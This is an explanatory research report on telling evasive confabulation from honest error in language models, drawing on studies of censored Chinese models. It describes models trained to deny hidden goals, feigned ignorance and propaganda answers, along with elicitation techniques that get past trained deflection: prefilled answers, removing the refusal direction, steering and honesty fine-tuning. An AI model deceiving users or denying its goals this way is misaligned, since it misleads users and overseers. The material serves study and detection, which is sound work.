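# Telling evasive confabulation apart from honest error in language models

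## What evasive confabulation and honest error are

Large language models write text by predicting likely continuations, one fragment at a time, and some of what they write is false. A fluent falsehood is usually called a hallucination, whatever its cause. A model may give a false account of a massacre because its training text contained too little about the event, or because its developer trained it to avoid the subject, and the two answers may look the same to a reader. *Honest error* is a false answer whose cause has nothing to do with the subject being sensitive. *Evasive confabulation* is invented content, such as a false fact or a made-up reason for refusing, that comes from a trained tendency to avoid the true answer.

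*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely case of honest error. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely case of evasive confabulation. The researchers asked Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions. It usually gave the official line that the government has always protected those traditions. Occasionally, another sample (a fresh run of the same question, which can differ because the model picks its words partly at random) gave a truthful answer, with facts that contradict the usual one.

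Both models contradicted themselves, so inconsistency alone does not distinguish evasive confabulation from honest error. DeepSeek-V3 gave dates scattered across the calendar, but when Qwen3 departed from its usual answer, it gave the correct one. This suggests that Qwen3 has the information but does not prove it, since a model guessing between two accounts from its training data would also sometimes give the correct one.

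### Four causes and what they predict

Honest errors come from either ignorance or slips. In the simplest case, *ignorance*, the model doesn't know the answer and produces a plausible one. In a *slip*, the model has what it needs to answer correctly but still gets the answer wrong. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a sister model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a model represented the correct answer internally while writing a wrong one.

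*Learned deflection* is a trained tendency to avoid the true answer on certain subjects by refusing, being vague, omitting facts or stating falsehoods. Evasive confabulation is the form of learned deflection in which the model makes things up. A *learned false account* is a falsehood that training has made the model's best answer, so the model has no truer answer to withhold. Kalai and colleagues note that models copy errors from their training text. A model trained only on official accounts of Xinjiang would presumably repeat them for the same reason.

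An evaluator can tell the causes apart by changing the question. *Neutral elicitation* means asking for the same fact with the suspected pressure removed. A *matched control* is a question of the same form and difficulty on a non-sensitive subject.

| Cause | Same question, many samples | Neutral elicitation | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Scattered wrong answers, or one favourite guess | Still wrong | Wrong about as often |
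| Slip | Often right, more so with room to work | No special gain | Slips about as often |
| Learned deflection | Refusals, vagueness or an approved line, sometimes the truth | The true answer appears | Mostly right |
| Learned false account | The same falsehood, steadily | The same falsehood | Mostly right |

Qwen3's answer on Xinjiang fits learned deflection best. Some of its sampled answers are truthful, and Casademunt and colleagues found that letting the censored models reason before answering made no significant difference to their honesty, which is evidence against a slip. But real cases are less clear-cut than the table. If neutral elicitation reliably produces the true answer, the model was not ignorant. If it fails, the pressure may still be affecting the model, the model may lack the answer, or it may have learned only the false account. The causes can also combine, since a model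 with patchy knowledge of a subject and training to avoid it can deflect on one detail and guess at the next.

### How training produces honest error

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus and picks up nearly all its facts. *Post-training* then shapes how it answers and what it declines, typically through example conversations and rewards for responses that people or other models rate highly.

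It is tempting to blame false answers on false training text. Kalai and colleagues show that pre-training would produce errors even from a flawless corpus. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Mix valid statements and random errors half and half, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The rate at which this classifier goes wrong, err_iiv, then sets a floor under err, the share of the model's own output that is false:

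err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the corpus, and pre-training tends to keep it small. So where a model cannot tell right statements from wrong ones, it will also write wrong ones. Spelling has a pattern to learn and gives little trouble. Birthdays have none.

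For facts without a pattern, the paper derives a simpler estimate that the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

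Post-training teaches the model to say "I do not know" to some extent, but the way developers score models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

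They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses t/(1 − t) points, and an abstention scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points, so a model with probability p of being right expects p − 3(1 − p) points, which is positive only when p is above 75%. With the scoring stated in the question, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

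This account does not depend on the question's topic. The incentive to guess is the same for a politician's birthday as for a botanist's, so if errors come from ignorance, error rates should be similar on a sensitive question and its matched control. The control has to match in difficulty. If an obscure protest appears once in the corpus and a famous football match appears ten thousand times, a difference in error rates between them would show only that rare facts are hard.

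### How training produces deflection

The incentives that produce deflection depend on the subject. If the example conversations decline questions about a banned movement, or the raters prefer an approved account of it, each round of training makes such replies more likely when the movement comes up. This training doesn't necessarily delete what the model learned before. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, describes the result as three steps: the model detects a sensitive subject, a learned policy routes it to some way of responding, and the model generates the text. Asked in Chinese about Tiananmen Square, one of four models produced party propaganda, one gave facts, one fabricated and one deflected. The internal states of all four distinguished political questions from ordinary ones perfectly, but Frank found that they distinguished food questions from technology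 questions just as easily. The interesting difference between the models was in their routing.

Some of the pressure comes from China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It requires providers to avoid any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", to filter all training data, and to keep at least 90% of sampled outputs free of 31 listed risks. It recommends fine-tuning on specially labelled safety data as one way to comply. Providers must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others. Because developers may not refuse a borderline question or let the model answer it freely, they have a reason to train an approved answer, although the standard does not prescribe inventing one. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek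 helped draft the standard.

It is less certain how far such rules explain what models do. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and were more often inaccurate, and the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the difference.

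The filtering rule also produces cases that don't fit neatly into the four causes. If a developer removes every document about an event because the subject is sensitive, the model may truly lack information about it. A false answer about the event is then not an honest error in the strict sense, but the model isn't deflecting either. Tests on the model alone will show that the information is missing, but only the training data can show why. If the developer keeps the approved documents, the model will probably learn a false account from them.

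Models learn deflection the way they learn any other habit, through training that makes some replies more likely and others less likely. This does not require the model to represent a listener or aim to mislead one. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly describes a system whose training incentives give its output the pattern of deception without any intention behind it. The developer may well have intended the behaviour, or nobody may have, as when training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse harmless questions that use the same words. The term "learned deflection" covers both cases.

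### The clinical word

"Confabulation" comes from neurology, where it has a more innocent meaning. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a man with memory impairments after frontal brain damage. He correctly says that he is married with four children, but he says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he says they were adopted, which is also false. Henry is sincere both times and fills the gaps in his memory with whatever seems plausible. A review of brain-lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, notes that the condition has been nicknamed "honest lying".

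Applied to Henry, the term "evasive confabulation" is close to a contradiction, because an evasive answer must avoid something and he has no reliable memory to avoid. But models resemble him in two ways. They can invent content without intending to deceive, and the reasons they invent for refusing are like Henry's second answer, which defended a false claim with a false explanation.

Research on language models mostly uses "confabulation" in the clinical sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, uses the word for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. In the terms above, this is ignorance, and DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays are a clear example.

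### From the 2023 scheme to current taxonomies

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to sort false answers by cause using a model's internal computations. While a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Liu and colleagues compared two models' answers with probes' predictions and sorted the disagreements into three kinds. They called a disagreement confabulation when the model was confidently wrong and the probe unsure, and "deception" when the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. The third kind, heterogeneity, meant that the answers were more accurate on some groups of questions and the probes on others.

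Disagreements of the "deception" kind were rare. They appeared in substantial numbers on only one of three question sets, CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. On that set, GPT-J scored 50.4% when asked directly, which is about chance, while its probe scored 71.0%. The paper attributes most of the probes' advantage to better-calibrated confidence and disclaims any inference about intentions. The scheme is still useful, but the rates are out of date because GPT-J and the other model, GPT2-XL, had no post-training from which to learn deflection.

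More recent taxonomies separate deception from honest error by whether the falsehood benefits the system. In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive when it leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the system's own, and the receiver then acts on that belief to the system's benefit. The definition doesn't require intention. They list three observable signs that distinguish deception from hallucination: the falsehood becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, recurs reliably in similar contexts, and measurably changes what people believe and do.

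Qwen3's answers about Xinjiang show the second mark and plausibly the third. The first is hard to apply because it is unclear what the model gains; the obvious beneficiary is a developer who must satisfy a regulator. Recurrence is also weaker evidence of evasion than it looks, since a model that has learned a false account will repeat it at least as steadily as a model that is deflecting.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale instead. In its example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts. It may have mixed evidence and agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. The words are identical in each case. The paper places the first two cases at the "behavioral"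 end of the scale and the third at the "strategic" end. Placing a case at the strategic end requires evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. Learned deflection belongs at the behavioral end until someone produces such evidence. Ignorance belongs there too, so the scale does not draw the distinction that matters for a censored answer.

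A narrower notion, the *knowing falsehood*, is more useful for this. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) define it in *Telling FIBS* as a statement that the model itself holds to be false, regardless of intent. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model holds a fact to be true: the conversation so far clearly states it, the model gives it with high probability under neutral elicitation, or the model's training could not have succeeded without the model absorbing it. Qwen3's occasional truthful samples do not meet this standard, because they came from the original question with the pressure still in place. A learned false account is not a knowing falsehood, and neither is a vague answer that asserts nothing false, however well it deflects.

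### Reading a detector's score

Most tests for telling evasive confabulation from honest error produce a score, and two figures describe how good that score is. Suppose a probe scores nine false answers whose causes are already known. Four deflections get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest errors get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Pairing each deflection with each honest error gives 20 pairs, and the deflection scores higher in 17 of them. The *AUROC* is that share, 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

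To act on the score, someone has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, the probe flags three of the four deflections and one of the five honest errors, the one that scored 0.7. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of innocent cases that it flags, is 20%. If deflections are rare, say 50 in 1,000 false answers, the same probe would flag about 38 deflections and 190 honest errors, so five flags in six would be wrong. Casademunt and colleagues set a much stricter threshold, at which their probes would flag only 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat responses.

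Both figures also depend on the labels being right. The labels often come from a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's answers, and its mistakes affect the AUROC without being visible in it.

The wording of an answer is not enough to label it. Suppose two models reply "I do not know" to a question about a banned protest. The first model's training data never mentioned the protest, so its reply is true. The second model gives the date and place as soon as someone asks with the pressure removed, so its reply is *feigned ignorance*, which means saying "I do not know" about information the model demonstrably has. Hollinsworth and colleagues worked with such a pair, two models that deny the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. An investigator needs the models' other answers, their activations or a record of their training to tell them apart.

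## Establishing what the model knows

A false answer is evasive only if the model knows the true one, but a false account that the model has learned can look just like censorship. An investigator therefore has to find out whether the model knows the true answer before asking why it gave a different one.

### Three tests of belief

The three kinds of evidence that Hollinsworth and colleagues accept for a model's belief suit different cases. Evidence in the conversation is the easiest to use. If a search shows that a file is missing and the model then tells the user that the file is there, anyone reading the transcript can see the contradiction. But a question about Tiananmen Square usually comes without documents. If an evaluator attached one, they would be testing whether the model reports what it has just read, not what it remembers.

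If a model's training required it to believe a very famous fact, we can safely infer that it does. For obscure facts, an outsider would need to see the training data, and even researchers who train the model themselves can't assume that it learned the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that training a model on documents about an invented fact sometimes implants the belief and sometimes doesn't, especially if the fact is implausible. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One of the models may not have believed that it had the goal, which would make its denials sincere.

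The remaining method is neutral elicitation, which should change the conversation only enough to remove the pressure, without adding a new push towards a particular answer. If the model then states the fact, Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that it also held the fact true in the original conversation. In one experiment, they asked each model multiple-choice exam questions ten times each and kept only the questions where all ten answers agreed. Then they added a hint pointing to a different option. When a model switched, they could compare its new answer with the one it gave without pressure.

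The pressure in that experiment came from a sentence in the prompt, which was easy to remove. On a censored subject such as Tiananmen, the pressure comes from the subject itself, which can't be removed from the question. Evaluators have to change something else, such as the format, the preceding conversation or the model's weights, and then debate whether the change was neutral.

### Not knowing, and knowing but erring

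Evidence that a model knows a fact is not enough to show that it was evading when it got the fact wrong. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, made an early attempt to separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors made despite having it. They asked three small models each trivia question six times, once taking the most probable answer and five times sampling at random. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was never right. They excluded questions that a model got right one to five times.

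They then changed the prompt and asked the known questions again. Although neither the questions nor the prompts involved sensitive subjects, the models got 4% to 24% of the questions wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. Error rates were highest when wrong answers to other questions came before the real one, but even an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" caused errors. Llama-3.1-8B, which had correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, now answered "Arctic fox".

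Adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, but at most about 3% on unknown ones. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested the same division by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it writes. Steering towards correct answers reduced errors by up to 22% where the model knew the answer and by less than 8% where it did not. They also found models making errors with high certainty despite knowing the answer, so a model's confidence in a false answer is no evidence that it doesn't know the true one.

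Larger models fail this way too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article's text up to the missing name or date and had it either fill the gap or answer a direct question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when answering directly they could not reliably recall 26% to 34% of all the facts. When they reasoned first, they still could not reliably recall 11% to 12%.

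A model that cannot reliably recall a quarter of ordinary Wikipedia facts will also miss some facts about Tiananmen, for reasons unrelated to politics. Rare facts are harder to recall. Of the facts it had stored, Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 85% from popular articles but only 63% from little-read ones. If a developer filters out most documents about a protest, the remaining facts become rare and presumably harder to recall, even if nobody trained the model to deflect. A matched control therefore has to be equally obscure. Reasoning before answering is also a useful check, because it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning models could not recall directly. This makes it more informative that reasoning did not help the censored Qwen3 models.

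### Asking neutrally, repeatedly and in rotation

The basic procedure is to ask the question several times, without hints, while varying details that should not matter to someone who knows the answer. For multiple-choice questions, these include the order of the options. Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model picks the right option in every rotation. With four options, the rotations are A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A, C-D-A-B and D-A-B-C, so the correct answer appears in each position once.

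A model that always picks the first option gets exactly one rotation right and fails. A model that guesses at random each time passes all four with probability

(1/4)⁴ = 1/256 ≈ 0.4%

so about four in every 1,000 questions it knows nothing about would pass as known. The calculation assumes that the guesses are independent, and a model's guesses often aren't. If it lacks the answer but one option sounds more plausible to it, it may pick that option in all four positions and will sometimes be right. Rotation catches a preference for a position but not a lucky preference for an answer. Repeated sampling has the same gap: ten identical answers show a settled belief, but not where it came from or whether it is correct.

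A strict test will also class some partly known questions as unknown. If a model picks the right option 90% of the time, independently in each rotation, it passes all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the test would class about a third of such questions as unknown. Dingeto acknowledges that his rule discards questions the model does not answer robustly and that this affects his detector's results.

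For free-form questions, evaluators vary the wording instead. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in 30 paraphrases that added no information, and also varied the instructions and the randomness of sampling. If any version produced the right answer, they counted the knowledge as accessible. The labels settled after about ten paraphrases, when their chance-corrected agreement with the labels from all 30 was around 0.8.

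Requiring one correct answer in any version is a much looser standard than requiring four out of four, and each suits a different purpose. An investigator should call a false answer evasive only if the model reliably gives the true one under neutral conditions, because a single success may be luck. Calling the model ignorant should require that it fail under every condition anyone has tried. Many facts will meet neither standard, and for those it is not yet known whether the model knows the answer.

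Failing every version of a question is only weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. Kim and colleagues note that trying more versions can only move a question from inaccessible to accessible, so their count of failures is an upper limit on what the model lacks. This matters most on sensitive subjects, where rewording a question doesn't remove the pressure to evade it. A model trained to give the party line however the question is worded would fail all 30 versions, even if it knew the answer. Kim and colleagues would then call its answer a "confabulation", their term for a confident error that no rewording corrects, and attribute it to absent or inaccessible knowledge.

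The format of the test should match the format of the suspect answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recognise an answer among four options when they could not produce it unaided. A model may therefore correctly answer multiple-choice questions about facts that it would have failed to state in free text, even under no pressure.

### What censored models can be brought to say

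Casademunt and colleagues ran the most complete test of this kind on models from ordinary developers, rather than models that researchers had trained to lie. They chose 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet, the Great Leap Forward and COVID, and had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, used ten to tune their methods and tested them on the other 90.

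They also needed a list of facts that a good answer would contain. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects, answered every question 20 times. GPT-5.2 broke the answers into single claims, and software merged near-duplicates. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why the authorities detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the facts included his part in drafting the manifesto Charter 08, the charge of "inciting subversion of state power", and the influence of Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 on the manifesto.

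Each censored model then answered each question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash graded every answer against every fact, recording whether the answer mentioned the fact, contradicted it or left it out. Vague statements counted as omissions. The researchers counted a fact as surfaced if more of the ten answers mentioned it than contradicted it.

Pooling alone raised the share of facts recovered from Qwen3-32B from 45% in an average single answer to 69% across ten. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the share rose from 14% to 26%. Part of the increase occurs because no single answer covers everything. GPT-4.1-mini's share also rose, from 82% to 98%, although it wasn't withholding facts. The contradictions are more informative than the increase, because the smaller Qwen model's answers contradicted 44% of the facts more often than they stated them.

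The researchers then tried several ways of weakening the censorship. Each tests a different idea about what the deflection depends on.

| What changes | What a gain would suggest | Facts surfaced, Qwen3-32B | Facts surfaced, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| An instruction to be truthful | The model deflects only when nobody asks for the truth | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| The answer's opening words are supplied | The deflection depends on how an answer starts | 77.4% | 36.7% |
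| The model continues the user's side of the chat | The deflection is confined to the assistant's side | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| The chat format is gone and the speaker is described as unbiased | The deflection is tied to the assistant role | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Truthful answers to other questions come first | The deflection weakens as a conversation fills up | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| The internal direction behind refusals is removed | The deflection shares machinery with refusing harmful requests | 85.7% | 42.5% |
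| Steering towards truthful statements | The model's internal representation of truth can override the deflection | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Training on honesty about unrelated subjects | A general habit of honesty carries over | 77.3% | 73.2% |

The smaller model shows how misleading a single failed method can be. Telling it to be truthful brought no improvement, so an evaluator who tried only that might have concluded that it lacked nearly three quarters of the facts. After the honesty training, it stated 73% of them. The results do not show why it did not state the remaining 27%. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's lower scores may reflect either stronger censorship or lower general ability.

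Elicitation drew more additional facts from larger models. DeepSeek-R1 gave 26% of the facts by default and 92% after a run of truthful answers to other questions. The same method raised the share from 41% to 87% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 67% for Qwen3.5-397B. For DeepSeek-R1 in particular, missing knowledge can explain very little of the low default rate.

The honesty training could not have taught the models these facts, because the training examples did not contain them. The examples showed an assistant admitting to deception or answering honestly on subjects unrelated to the censored ones. A model could not learn from such a conversation that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996. A Western model that wrote the examples could in principle have passed on the knowledge, but examples written by Qwen models generally worked better than those written by Anthropic's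 Claude.

The training could have changed how a model guesses. A model that becomes more willing to criticise the Chinese government will guess some of the reference facts correctly by expecting the worst. Some are also easy to guess, such as the fact that videos of a 2019 incident in the Hong Kong metro circulated widely on social media. The same worry applies more strongly to the method that drops the chat format, because its text presents the approved answer as biased and so hints at what the true one looks like. This is not neutral elicitation by Hollinsworth and colleagues' standard. Names, dates and details such as the link to Charter 77 are much better evidence of knowledge than general claims of repression.

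It is also unclear how much of the benefit of honesty training came from teaching honesty. Training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful. So did filling the conversation with random chat, which produced most of the benefit that truthful examples did. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that further training may undo the censorship training, or that learning to follow instructions may itself promote honesty. But the gain disappeared when they replaced Alpaca's answers with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2, so not just any extra training works. The original answers may have pulled the models towards non-Chinese values. The explanation matters a great deal for any claim that the models were taught to be honest, but little for establishing what they know, because neither the ordinary chat data nor the honesty data contain the censored facts.

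The percentages don't measure how often these models mislead people, because the researchers asked for questions that Chinese models were likely to censor, then kept roughly the worst tenth. They scored a refusal at 50 points and a falsehood close to zero, so the selection favoured questions that drew false claims over those that drew refusals. They note that with questions the models always refused, the baselines would have looked far worse, and removing the refusal direction would probably have undone most of the censorship. Because the selection relied on five answers, some questions scored badly by chance, and a fresh set of answers would probably have scored a little better without any intervention. The comparison between methods is still valid because the baseline uses fresh answers too.

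### Whether the belief is the model's own

If a model states a fact reliably once the pressure is gone, it may still not have believed that fact when it said otherwise. Smith and colleagues argue that a falsehood can be a conditioned response with no belief behind it. They give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model would give the same answer whether it registers that the answer is false or has been taught that a different answer is right when Alice asks.

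Neutral elicitation cannot settle what a model believed when it gave a false answer, because it shows what the model says in a different conversation. Investigators can check ordinary answers for consistency by asking again in several wordings, but a model that is keeping up a falsehood may keep it up through those questions too. The evidence therefore has to come from outside the original conversation, and the investigator has to assume that the belief carries over. People sometimes reveal what they believe by acting against their own words, but a chat model that only writes text takes no other actions to compare with what it says.

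The objection is strong against calling Qwen3's answers knowing falsehoods. It is much weaker against calling them learned deflection, since a conditioned reflex can also be learned deflection. The model's grading of its own answers and probes of its activations give more direct evidence on the separate question of whether it treats its statement as false while writing it.

Models also readily take on roles, and an answer given in a role may not be the model's own view. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen. When Gemini played openly fictional characters, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it name itself correctly. The Qwen identity was very hard to dislodge, though merely asking Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, an investigator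 who compared its answers with and without that prompt would find that they contradict each other even though Gemini was not lying.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a case in which a denial's sincerity depends on the model's role. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally towards free-tier users. Their probe flagged 94% of the denials made to business customers as false, but only 2% of those made to free-tier users. They suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no such goal, even though both personas share the same weights.

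This leaves open whether the "unbiased" speaker or the default assistant expresses a censored model's view, and the model may not have a single view. But playing a role cannot give a model the date of Li Hongzhi's departure if it never learned it, so answers given in a role can still show what information the model has. Some of the best evidence does not depend on a role. Qwen3-VL-8B surfaced 73% of the facts, and DeepSeek-R1 92%, while answering as the ordinary assistant. A model may also invent things to fit a role. It may exaggerate when playing a dissident as readily as it may deny facts when playing a government spokesman, so such an answer is evidence of knowledge only where it matches independently verified facts.

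## Classifying the answers, including vague and hedged ones

After establishing which facts a model knows, an investigator must record how the model answers questions about them. Someone reads each answer and assigns it a category, or *code*, and any behaviour without a code is missing from the results. For example, if a study counts only refusals, its results will show nothing wrong with a model that answers every question with propaganda.

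### Seven codes

The table applies seven codes to sample answers to the question "Why did the authorities detain Liu Xiaobo in 2008?", which Casademunt and colleagues asked their censored models. The sample answers are made up for illustration.

| Code | When it applies | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Gives the key facts and nothing false | "He had helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. A court later convicted him of inciting subversion." |
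| Openly refused | Declines to answer | "I can't discuss this topic." |
| Feigned ignorance | Claims not to know a fact that the model demonstrably has | "I have no information about the reasons." |
| Vague | Responds but commits to nothing checkable | "Many factors may have played a part, and views differ." |
| Key facts omitted | True and specific, but leaves out what matters | "Police took him from his Beijing home that December, and he later stood trial." |
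| Slanted | Presents one side's framing as settled | "The authorities acted according to law to protect social stability." |
| False | States something untrue | "He had organised a strike at a Beijing car factory." |

Coders need the list of key facts before they start, because an answer can omit one and still contain only true sentences. They should code "I have no information" as *claimed* ignorance until neutral elicitation shows that the model can produce the fact. The codes describe the answers and do not explain why the model gave them.

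An answer can need more than one label. In a study by Frank, human reviewers coded Chinese-language answers to political questions and marked 94% of those from Qwen2.5-7B as propaganda and 22% as factually wrong, so at least 16% received both labels. Allowing only one label per answer would have hidden either the slant or the error in those cases. Hedging also needs its own yes-or-no field, because a hedged answer can be accurate, as in "He was probably detained over Charter 08." A vague answer differs from a hedged one in that it makes no claim specific enough to check.

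Researchers who study political interviews use a similar scheme, which *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Syed and Pedersen, 2026) applies to interviews with US presidents. It sorts answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies, and then into nine finer types. Claims of ignorance and open refusals count as clear non-replies, while partial, general and deflecting answers count as ambivalent. The scheme grades only clarity, so a fluent falsehood would presumably count as a clear reply. Classifying language models' answers therefore also requires the extra codes for slant and falsehood.

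### What refusal counts miss

Frank asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese, on subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the slant of each answer from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts). The last row shows a model from Zhipu, another Chinese company.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Mean slant of the other answers |
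|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| GLM-4-9B | – | 3 of 16 | 1.08 |

Between 2025 and 2026, refusals in the Qwen family fell from 25% to zero while the slant score rose to its maximum. Counting only refusals would suggest that the censorship had ended. It would also rank GLM-4-9B as more censored than the 2026 Qwen models, although GLM-4-9B answered the 13 questions it didn't refuse almost neutrally.

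The trend rests on little data. A 25% refusal rate on 16 questions is only four refusals, and the rate had risen before it fell. Refusals were also hard to separate from answers, since two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short censorship scripts that the judge tagged as resembling refusals. Nobody has checked the perfect slant scores against human labels. However, the judge gave scores of about 1 to answers about comparable Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, so it wasn't calling everything slanted. The human reviewers' 94% for Qwen2.5-7B is also consistent with the judge's high scores. The small rise from 4.83 to 5.00 means little, but the high scores throughout the family are hard to dismiss.

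Software that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" also misses evasive answers that don't contain them. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, cite an answer in which Qwen3-Next-80B did not decline the question but praised the government's internet policy and added that public discourse in China "remains vibrant". They replaced phrase matching with a judge model that labels several sampled answers as refusals or non-refusals. Their score weights each answer by its probability and subtracts the non-refusals' share of the weight from the refusals' share. A score of 0.4 means that refusals make up 70% of the weight.

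This catches the propaganda, but only by counting it as a kind of refusal. The score therefore shows that a model avoids a question, but not how. An investigator looking for evasive confabulation needs to know how, because a plain refusal contains no invented claims.

### Hedges, equivocation and strategic vagueness

A *hedge* is a word or phrase, such as "probably" or "it seems", that changes how firmly a speaker commits to a claim, usually by weakening it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) traces the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that many statements are true to a degree and that hedges adjust that degree. *Equivocation* is wording that leaves the answer open to several readings, such as "many factors could be involved".

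Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, use the term *strategic vagueness* for ambiguous or overcautious language on complex or controversial questions, including equivocation, excessive hedging and weasel words such as "some experts believe". They describe its goal as avoiding accountability by making no claim that could be proved false. This report uses the term, without assuming that goal, for vagueness that depends on the subject rather than on what the model knows.

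Hedging is often honest. A model that is unsure of a botanist's birthday should say so. A hedge is *warranted* if it reflects the model's uncertainty and *evasive* if the model demonstrably knows the answer. Either kind can use the same wording, such as "possibly", so the investigator needs the knowledge test to tell them apart.

### Testing whether a hedge is evasive

The test uses only facts that the model gives reliably under neutral elicitation. The investigator asks for them in ordinary wording, some on sensitive subjects and some on neutral ones with matched prompts, and counts the answers that hedge the fact itself:

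excess hedging = hedging rate on known sensitive facts − hedging rate on known neutral facts

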